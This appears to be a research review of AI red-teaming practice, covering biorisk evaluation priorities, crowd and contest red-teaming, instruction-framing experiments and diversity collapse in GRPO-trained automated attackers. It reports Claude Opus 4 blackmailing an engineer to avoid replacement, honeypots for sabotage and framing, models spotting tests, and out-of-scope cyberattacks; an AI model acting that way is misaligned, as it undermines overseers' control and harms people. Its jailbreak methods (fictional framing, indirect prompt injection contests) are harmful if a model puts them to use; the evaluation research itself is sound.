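A long list of biological tests can also make the question look closer to settled than it is. Epoch AI found that simple question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached the top scores on most of the public ones. A low score is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and saw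 no benefit from the model, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. A developer would therefore learn very little about the lone novice from another virology quiz, and could learn a lot from a large laboratory study. By the definition of fixation used here, developers seem to run too many quizzes but not too much laboratory work.

### The case for concentrating on epidemics

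Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the company's priorities with two main reasons. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Materials and equipment for biological work have also become cheaper and easier to get, so knowledge, which language models supply, now makes up more of the remaining barrier. An outbreak is also very hard to reverse, which is a factor in OpenAI's framework as well. Anthropic concedes that help for non-experts is "far from the only scenario" and says that governments know more about what attackers intend.

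The most careful version of this argument comes from GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studies what he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". A lone wolf here means one to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads. Righetti sets this scenario within a larger range of actors:

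| Actor | Budget | Covered by Righetti's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One to five non-experts | $10,000 to $1 million | Yes |
| One to five people with relevant PhDs | $10,000 to $1 million | Yes |
| A group with up to tens of relevant PhDs | $1 million to $100 million | No |
| A larger group, possibly with state ties | $10 million to $1 billion | No |
| A world-class team, probably with state ties | $100 million to $10 billion | No |

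He then estimates how much AI could change the risk. If AI gave an extra tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helped them plan an attack, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

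Severity can still outweigh probability. On Righetti's central estimate, AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Attacks that kill 100 people each would have to succeed 120 more times a year to add as many. Anyone who wants developers to move effort from epidemics to smaller attacks has to believe either that AI will make smaller attacks far more common or that Righetti's estimate is much too high. The second belief is reasonable, given how rare bioterrorism has been and how much of Righetti's model rests on judgement.

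Righetti's case for the lone wolf is weaker than his case for the epidemic. He chose this actor partly because lone wolves are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to improve their chances. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that they pose the largest risk, because he makes no matching estimate for groups or states. Slightly improving a capable group's chances could matter more than greatly improving an incapable individual's. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction by the estimate Righetti cites, falls outside his definition because more than five members worked on the weapons. Amazon's attacker, by contrast, has less money than anyone in the table.

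Righetti acknowledges this, calling his scenario "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway". He limited his scope to go deeper, and he wants separate analyses of anthrax and of state programmes. His wider taxonomy includes accidental release and the use of a weapon purely as a threat. An exercise whose attacker always wants mass casualties would miss both.

### Two different objections

Hersman and Nelson argue that the technical work behind chemical weapons, explosives and non-transmissible biological agents is different enough to need its own tests. They don't deny that a pandemic would be worse, but they argue that these other attacks are more probable and could still kill many people. They also suggest that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system that reacts only to the worst case would miss an early warning. They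 offer no case of this happening. Their argument for separate tests is much stronger, and results published five months later by Gupta and colleagues give it some experimental support.

Neither side has the figures to settle how effort should be divided. Hersman and Nelson don't estimate how likely the smaller attacks are, and Righetti estimates only one scenario. Even without those figures, a developer with five or ten biological tests and no chemical one would probably learn more from a first chemical test than from another biological one, even if biology remains the greater danger. The same reasoning applies to groups, but less clearly to states, because an outside tester has little idea what a state programme already knows. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a RAND agenda drawn from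 five expert workshops, includes both state and non-state threats as subjects for research, which suggests that much of the groundwork for such tests is still missing.

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, which is about US defence policy rather than model testing, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) object that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine and China's military rethinks biological warfare. Their complaint sounds similar to Hersman and Nelson's, but Hersman and Nelson would add scenarios to the list, whereas Arnold and Mauroni would first ask what evidence supports the ones already on it. A longer list of imagined attacks could worsen the problem Arnold and Mauroni describe.

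They offer little evidence that imagined threats displace real ones in the case of AI. They report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for twenty years, and attribute the loss of expertise to a long series of closed offices and cancelled meetings. Much of this happened before language models were useful in a laboratory. Developers' spending on tests also doesn't come out of the defence budget.

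Their advice about evidence is more useful to red teams. They want planners to rely on records of real incidents, such as a University of Maryland database on CBRN plots by non-state actors, which lost its government funding in 2024. They suggest companies could help pay for it. Gupta and colleagues already follow this approach partly, having modelled their personas on real attackers and set some of their thresholds by how often known plots had succeeded. But past incidents are a poor guide to attacks that only AI makes possible. A developer that waited for a precedent would have no reason to test for the change Righetti is trying to estimate.

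### How benchmarks spread across risks

Reviews of safety benchmarks give a wider view because they can sort many tests by the risk each one covers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that sorts risks into four quadrants by whether people are aware of them and how well they understand them. The review reports systematic imbalances in what the benchmarks cover.

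*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how well existing benchmarks cover ten categories of risk for agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. It rates coverage as high for tool misuse and unsafe actions, but moderate for direct misuse, in which a user asks for something harmful, and for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

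These ratings can't confirm or refute a claim about lone virus terrorists, because "direct misuse" is a single category, whether the user is a teenager or an intelligence service and whether the aim is fraud or a weapon. Epoch AI's counts are more concrete, but they cover only biology and date from 2025. To measure fixation on one pairing of actor and harm, a reviewer would have to record both for every test, and Zhang's comparison shows that many developers don't specify the actor.

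### The blackmail scenario and its successors

One well-known test of model failures is a blackmail scenario that Anthropic published in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 works for a fictional company and learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible is having an extramarital affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair unless it could stay. Notebookcheck gave the rate in its headline, *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail in 84 percent*. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rate does not show how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

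Anthropic kept using the scenario, both to test models and as a target for training. According to Claw Times, the company came to score its models on three "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial situations of this type, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it still misbehaved "much more frequently" than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

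Anthropic then tried material unrelated to blackmail, including documents about the character it wanted Claude to have and stories about AI systems behaving well. This material and a set of examples about giving difficult advice cut the blackmail rate in early experiments from 65% to 19%. Later models scored perfectly on all three honeypots. So blackmail did become a stock test at Anthropic for a time, though it was one of three. Once every new model passes, the test can still detect a regression but can no longer show which of two models is safer.

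The 2026 system cards cover a much broader set of failures than the one in the email story. Neither the July card for Opus 5 nor the September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on blackmail, although blackmail may still be one of many situations tested. Both cards centre on an automated behavioural audit that scores a wide range of conduct, including cooperation with misuse, misleading users and harmful acts on the model's own initiative. Anthropic also monitors how its staff use the models internally and tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task undetected.

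Anthropic's September card includes a section on potential blind spots in its audit and another on models that attempt cyberattacks outside the scope of their task. The July card had neither heading. Between the two cards, the company disclosed incidents during cyber evaluations, which it cites as its reason for raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". These incidents seem to have prompted at least one of the new tests.

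It is harder to tell whether models recognise the blackmail story when they meet it again. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't mention this. That finding concerns tests in general. The Sonnet 4.5 result is more relevant, because that model did well on familiar types of situation and worse on unfamiliar ones. Recognition would explain that pattern, but so would the simpler possibility that the model learned a narrow habit without considering whether it was being tested. To separate the two, a tester could compare the model's behaviour in the published story and in a new one that offers the same temptation in a different setting, and check whether the model treats either as a test.

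Until someone publishes such a comparison, a result showing no blackmail by a recent model is weak evidence, because the model may have seen the plot in training. Claude Opus 5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, a year after Fortune and many others described the plot.

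## How recruitment and instructions steer testers

A fixed list of scenarios doesn't settle who does the testing, what the organisers ask for or what they reward. Records of several large exercises show that testers spread their attempts very unevenly. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the instructions, and in 2026 a group of researchers used simulated testers to try to find out.

### Crowd workers in 2022

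Anthropic ran one of the first large exercises and left most of the choices to the testers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic instructed them to make an AI assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a short list of sample topics, encouraged creativity, and told them to choose subjects within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually each on a different topic, and workers could take on more tasks.

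About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, or some 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. This doesn't prove that the attempts were alike, since one person can have many ideas. But Ganguli and colleagues also found workers reusing a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", with different groups and letters. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, so a worker with a template could earn more per hour. The 17 Upwork testers earned $20 an hour and had no such incentive, but they are too few to show whether hourly pay leads to more varied attacks.

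Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific workers had distorted the results, and found that their comparison of models still held. The check doesn't show whether 50 prolific workers thought of as many harms as 324 equally active workers would have.

Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attempts with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, trafficking, terrorism and cruelty to animals were less common. The wording of the instructions probably contributed to this pattern, since people who hear "obnoxious" and "offensive" will naturally think of insults. But the sample topics and the advice about upsetting material could have had the same effect, and Anthropic didn't vary the instructions between groups, so these causes can't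 be separated.

The exercise also missed a type of harm and a method of attack. Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, though the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues say they could have suggested this in the instructions but preferred to be less prescriptive. Anthropic's own staff, a much smaller group who knew the models well, tested informally and found a type of role-play attack that the crowd's data didn't contain.

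### Points, prizes and public contests

Organisers of later events recruited more widely and used scores to direct the testers. In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, with models supplied by leading AI companies. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a note from the White House science office, calls it the first public event of this kind. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 2,244 users and 164,208 messages. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the event lasted two and a half days and included eight models.

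The organisers wanted testers unlike the companies' own. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 220 community college students took part, along with people from organisations that have tended to be left out when new technology first arrives. One organiser told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people from different backgrounds speak and reason differently, so they would use the models in ways insiders might not.

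The organisers limited participants' choice of harms to 21 challenges on a game board, each worth a set number of points. KQED reports 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure or event, or to defame a celebrity, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. A participant who wanted a high score would do better with the 20-point challenges if they were more than two and a half times as likely to succeed in the same amount of time. The points therefore encouraged people to try some harms over others, whether or not the organisers meant them to reflect the size of the risk. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, but the totals don't show whether a few people had most of them or whether the 50-point challenges attracted more attempts.

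According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organisers of a later DEF CON exercise instead asked participants to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't already cover. Testers therefore gained nothing by confirming a known weakness. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a pilot for the US standards agency NIST in which 457 people tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, but a target of "as many as possible" gives people a reason to repeat whatever works.

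Other organisers recruit for knowledge of a particular harm. A Singapore exercise tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, which only people who know those languages could do well. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions of about 45 minutes in which 20 people who had been targets of stereotyping made 82 attempts, 52 of which succeeded. This kind of recruitment deliberately gives up breadth, but it can find examples that outsiders would miss. The participants in the stereotyping study averaged about four attempts each, which is too few to show how anyone's approach develops.

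Prize contests attract far more attempts, and their organisers usually write the scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against AI agents in 44 prescribed scenarios. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Rewarding the total favours people who reuse a working attack, but anyone hoping to be first has to try something nobody has managed yet. Zou and colleagues say they used several leaderboards to encourage diverse strategies, but this doesn't show which prize influenced testers more.

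In a 2026 contest on the same platform, run by the testing company Gray Swan, 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 50 most active people, about 11% of the total, accounted for some 88% of the activity, or about 4,800 attempts each, compared with roughly 80 each for everyone else. Effort was also uneven across models and scenarios, although most models drew a similar number of people, between 130 and 160.

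The organisers fixed the list of scenarios at 41, so even the busiest participants couldn't narrow it, but they could narrow the range of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that differed by only a few words. In the largest group, one person used 63 near-copies of a single text to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These were a small share of the contest's 8,648 successes, and it was useful to learn that one text worked so widely, but they reveal much less than 63 unrelated attacks would have.

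None of these reports appears to track how individual testers' attempts changed between rounds, although Anthropic's workers could complete multiple tasks and the 2026 contest ran in three waves. The closest evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who plot successes against attempts for each model. For several models the curve steepens after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because people had found an effective attack and were reusing it. The curves combine everyone's attempts, so they don't show whether individuals narrowed their approach or the mix of participants changed. Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest every quarter, which would make it possible to follow individuals.

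### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

The exercises differ in their recruits, rewards and models as well as their instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a review of existing instructions, then a controlled simulation. It builds on Feffer's 2024 review, which argued that red-teaming lacks structure.

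The new review covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways the instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the testers' expertise, the system under test, the rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method of judging success, the required format, the limits on time or queries, whether testers work at the same time, and the incentives.

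Instructions to testers range from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may give their testers almost entirely different instructions. Instructions for people usually begin with a goal and may add suggested topics or rules about what not to do. Instructions for models usually begin by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and often tell the model that no ethical limits apply.

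The review's appendix lists 21 manual exercises in which organisers chose specific categories of harm beforehand and only five that were open-ended. Anthropic's 2022 study is one of the five, so its loose instructions were unusual. Of the 19 manual exercises whose size the appendix gives, 15 had fewer than 100 testers.

Some researchers withhold their red-teaming instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing what they told the testers. Spoken clarifications at in-person events are usually lost. The review therefore describes only the instructions that organisers chose to publish, which may be more careful than the rest.

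### Forty-five sets of instructions

For the simulation, Feffer and colleagues took five real templates, written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrite each template for each of three types of harm (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific also emphasized instructions for making ricin, a poison.

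The same language model then acted as the tester. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and refined them with an existing automated method, which uses the target's replies to improve the next attempt. Across five target models, this came to 22,500 attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, another language model, scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 valid results. The attacker, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

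The table gives the attack success rates for each domain and level of specificity.

| Harm in the instructions | Least specific | Intermediate | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Averaged across the three domains, attacks succeeded least often with instructions of intermediate specificity. Only psychological harm follows this pattern. In the other two domains, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, so the average would be a poor guide for writing instructions about weapons. Results also varied by target. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, physical-harm attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.139 with the broadest instructions and about 0.05 with either of the narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming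 a severe harm triggers refusals, which a vague request can avoid.

A lower success rate doesn't mean the specific instructions are worse. A tester who asks about ricin and gets a refusal has learned something about the safeguard against ricin. A tester with a broad brief can switch to something easier, and may succeed without testing the case that worried the developer. The three columns therefore show success rates for somewhat different tasks, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues identified in comparisons of attack success rates generally.

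### Examples, definitions and length

Instructions with examples had a success rate of 0.217, against 0.144 for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 0.151 against 0.187. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples give the attacker a pattern to copy, while definitions set a limit that may prompt a refusal. Short and long instructions, at 0.180 and 0.192, did better than medium-length ones, at 0.149. After adjustment for the other factors, short instructions did better than long ones.

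These comparisons are weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues assigned the domain and the level of specificity themselves, but they didn't add or remove examples or definitions. They compared templates that already had them with templates that didn't, and the templates also differ in tone, rules and much else. They acknowledge this and note that the templates with definitions may have been less effective for some other reason.

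Five templates are too few to establish the effects of examples and definitions, though the effects may well be real and the one for examples is large. There are only ten ways to divide five templates into a group of two and a group of three. If examples had no effect, the two templates with examples would still be the most successful one time in ten by chance, however many attacks the researchers ran with each template. The reported significance levels are lower, below 0.001 for examples and 0.042 for definitions, but they rest largely on the thousands of attacks.

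Feffer and colleagues also repeated the simulation with an unnamed frontier model, both as attacker and as target. As attacker, it revised the instructions itself and produced a further 22,500 attack prompts. Success rates rose when it attacked and fell when it was the target, but the main patterns were the same. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to GLM-4.7-Flash, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the templates that contained them.

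### How much the choice of harm matters

Someone planning an exercise will probably most want to compare how much the choice of harm and the choice of model affect an attack's chance of success. Feffer and colleagues' statistical model gives each harm domain and each target model its own shift in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an attack succeeds divided by the probability that it fails. These shifts had a standard deviation of 0.214 for domains and 0.273 for targets. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 1.24 for domains and 1.31 for targets. If an attack had a 17% chance of success, the domain increase alone would raise it to about 20%, and the target increase alone to about 21%.

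Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. The figures support this only loosely, because one standard deviation comes from three domains and the other from five targets, and estimates from so few cases can be far off. All five targets also had open weights. The frontier model was harder to attack than the general pattern among them would suggest, so a wider selection of targets might have made the choice of model look more important.

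It is also debatable whether the choice of harm is a "framing effect", the term in the paper's title. Psychologists use the term when people respond differently to the same problem because it is presented differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiments, the options were mathematically equivalent, but asking for psychological harm instead of physical harm changes the problem itself. If developers had guarded their models better against one harm than the other, success rates would differ even if the wording had no effect on testers. The results for examples, definitions and length are closer to framing, but those are the results that depend on the five templates.

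### Is coverage "a design decision"?

Feffer and colleagues conclude more broadly that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". Part of this is true without any experiment, since a clean result gives no assurance about harms that the instructions, or the developer's earlier risk categories, left out. Feffer and colleagues are also right that a success rate is very hard to interpret without the instructions behind it, and publishing at least a description of them, as they recommend, would take little effort.

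But the simulation measured how often attacks succeeded at prescribed harms, while coverage depends on how many kinds of harm testers find. A higher success rate can come with narrower coverage. For example, one set of instructions might produce 20 successes in 100 attempts, all variations on one threat, while another produces ten successes in 100 attempts, each revealing a different kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues report that the content of the attacks also changed with the instructions, but they ran statistical tests only on success.

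Anthropic's study suggests that testers can still discover unexpected attacks when the instructions are open. The researchers were surprised to find a small cluster of attacks about animal abuse and another that subtly sought misinformation. The workers also made 916 attempts to extract personal information, and reviewers often had to tag attacks "Other" because the prepared categories didn't fit. But nobody suggested attacks involving code, and no worker tried any. A reasonable reading is that narrow instructions limit what testers can find, while open ones make the results depend more on who the testers are.

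The simulation can't test that second possibility, because its tester was a language model with a fixed level of expertise and no incentives. It also couldn't get bored or draw on experience of being stereotyped. Language models are known to react to details of a prompt, even its formatting, that a person would probably ignore. The effect of length in particular may not carry over to people, who can skim long instructions or ask what they mean. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

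### What a human experiment would need

An experiment with people would first have to separate the features that the five templates combine. Researchers could write each set of instructions with and without examples, with and without definitions, and at several lengths, then assign the versions to testers at random. They would need many base texts, so that one unusually good template couldn't determine the result. Every group would test the same version of the same model for the same amount of time.

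At least some groups would also need freedom to choose their harms, or the range of harms covered could hardly vary. One group might receive only a general goal, another a list of harms, and a third an assigned actor and harm for each tester. The researchers would then count the different harms each group found in an equal number of attempts, and separately count the different attack methods. Reviewers who don't know which instructions a tester received should classify the harms and methods. They would need training, because reviewers' agreement in Anthropic's study on whether an attack had succeeded was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when their ratings were reduced to success or failure. Specialists would have to judge answers about weapons or drugs.

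The number of people matters more than the number of attempts. Detecting a difference as large as the one for examples, 21.7% against 14.4%, would take about 430 attempts per group if all attempts were independent, by a conventional calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level). But attempts by one person tend to resemble each other. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, this factor is 2.9. Each group would then need about 1,250 attempts from 63 people for a single comparison of success rates. A limit on attempts per person would also stop 50 enthusiasts from supplying most of the data, as happened in 2022 and 2026.

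To test how recruitment affects testers, researchers would run the same experiment with crowd workers, security specialists and experts in the relevant harms, and randomise the instructions within each group. They could also randomise pay within each group, with some testers earning an hourly rate, some a fee per success, and some a bonus for each new kind of failure. Several sessions with the same people would show whether testers return to whatever worked the first time, and whether they do so sooner when paid per success.

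Such an experiment can also distress the people in it. Feffer and colleagues came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reading the outputs of their simulation, and Anthropic let its workers choose their own topics partly to protect them. Assigning topics at random removes that protection, so participants would need the right to decline a topic. The researchers would have to record who declined which topics, because refusals will also narrow the testing if people mostly avoid the same few subjects.

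## How automated attackers narrow over repeated rounds

An automated attacker is a language model that writes attacks on another model. Its changes from round to round are much easier to follow than a human tester's, because researchers can save every attempt, verdict and change to the attacker during training. In 2026 several groups used such records to study diversity collapse, in which a trained attacker drifts towards near-identical attacks as it succeeds more often.

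*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained with computing power on the scale of some of its largest runs of this type. OpenAI has used earlier versions in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues list diversity among their goals and say a strong attacker should not collapse to a single style of attack. If it does, the model trained against it may learn to resist that style and little else.

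### One round of training

In each round, the attacker receives a behaviour, meaning something harmful that the target model should refuse to do, and writes a group of attempts to elicit it. The target answers each attempt, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each answer as a success or a failure. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the adjusted attacker starts the next round.

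Much of this research uses an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the reward for the attempt, which in the simplest version is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. The result, *A*, is called the advantage. The algorithm makes the words of that attempt more probable if *A* is positive and less probable if it is negative.

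Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Suppose also that six of the attempts follow one pattern, such as presenting the request as fiction, and three of those six succeed. Their scores sum to +3.46. The other ten attempts, which include one success, sum to −3.46. The update therefore favours the pattern, and the next group will probably contain more such attempts.

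A pattern becomes more common whenever its success rate is above the group's average, so a pattern that works fairly often can still become less common. In a hypothetical later round, 12 of the 16 attempts follow the favoured pattern and eight of them succeed, while two of the other four succeed. The scores of those four sum to −1.03 because their success rate of 50% is below the group's 62.5%.

The formula also gives four successes the same scores whether they used one pattern or four. A pattern that doesn't appear in the group gets no score, so the attacker can't learn that it works. If every attempt succeeds, all the scores are zero, so they don't move an attacker with one reliable pattern towards a second. A single success among 16 attempts scores +3.87, more than twice as much as each of four successes, so the first pattern that happens to work is strongly reinforced.

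GRPO limits how much training changes the attacker in two ways. It caps the benefit of changing a word's probability too far in a single update, and it penalises the attacker for drifting from the original model. Neither mechanism rewards variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on training models to reason, argues that the drift penalty doesn't stop a model from settling on one high-scoring answer among several.

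### Collapse onto a few framings

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reports that a Microsoft team's GRPO-trained attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of framings. Training with the team's method, AdvGRPO, raised the success rate of the larger attacker's single-message attacks against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% on a held-out part of AdvBench, a public list of harmful behaviours. But when the team read samples of the attacks, they found that the attacker almost always wrapped the request in the same kind of fiction and varied only the phrasing.

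They tried two existing remedies, both of which act on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The first gave the attacker a bonus for unpredictable opening words. It raised the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 73%. A somewhat larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The second remedy rebalanced the updates to keep entropy steady, and left both the distance and the success rate unchanged. Even with the bonus, the attacker stayed within a fairly narrow range of fictional and professional pretexts, so an attacker can evidently vary its wording without varying its approach much.

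The narrow range of attacks may also have affected the target. In some runs, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the target alongside the attacker, which is called co-training. With the larger attacker, co-training cut the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests from 18.8% to 4.7%. The success rate of a collection of jailbreaks unlike the attacker's own fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The team suggests that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the difference, but they didn't train a target against a more varied attacker to check.

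The researchers compared the trained attackers with each other on variety, but not with the untrained attacker, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety the training removed. The attacker also worked from an instruction that described an attack strategy, and part of its reward depended on following that strategy, so some of the narrowness could come from the instruction. The researchers mention that using several instructions might help, but they didn't try it.

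### Three runs and a measure of lost variety

Two studies from November 2026 address both problems. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026), also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the collapse with a simpler design. The attacker was given no strategy descriptions and was rewarded only for success. Before every update, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, or 1,536 in all. After every second attacker update, the target was trained to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had just given. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

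To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours after every update. An encoder, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converted each attack into a point in space. Texts with similar meanings lie in similar directions, and the cosine distance between two texts grows with the angle between them. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares these distances before and after training:

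ADR(*u*) = Σ d_b(*u*) / Σ d_b(0)

In this formula, d_b(*u*) is the average distance between all pairs of valid attacks on behaviour *b* after *u* updates, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. Both sums run over all behaviours with at least two valid attacks at each point. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a ratio of 0.60. A fresh set of attacks from the same trained attacker gave 0.61.

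| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attacks that succeed, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attacks that succeed, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| ADR after 24 updates, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful. In two runs, the spread increased before falling. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second. A team that checked an attacker only in the first few rounds could conclude that training had broadened its attacks.

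Before the experiment, Tava decided to count a loss of variety only if ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. All three runs met this standard after 24 updates, and none did at the two earlier checks. Tava had already seen that the intervals were below 0.75 after 22 updates, and ended the training after the 24th, partly for budget reasons. Stopping at a favourable moment can make a result look more certain than it is, especially when the measure fluctuates. In the first run, ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Still, all three runs showed the decline, so the timing is unlikely to explain all of it.

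Attack length is a more serious complication. The attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and the encoder tends to place longer attacks on the same behaviour closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADR was higher, at about 0.7, and all three intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. The attacks therefore still lost variety after correcting for length, but it is less certain that the loss exceeds a quarter.

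### What ADR can miss

ADR measures distance between texts, which is only loosely related to the number of strategies behind them. Tava's first and third runs ended with the same ADR, 0.63, but very different mixes of strategies. By an automated classification, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the successes in the first run after its last update. In the third run it accounted for 32%, and three other families of attacks had substantial shares.

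An experiment in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this. It measured the similarity of attacks that shared a harmful aim, a strategy or both, using two encoders and two lists of strategies. Changing only the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the aim lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An encoder mostly picks up the topic, which stays the same in ADR.

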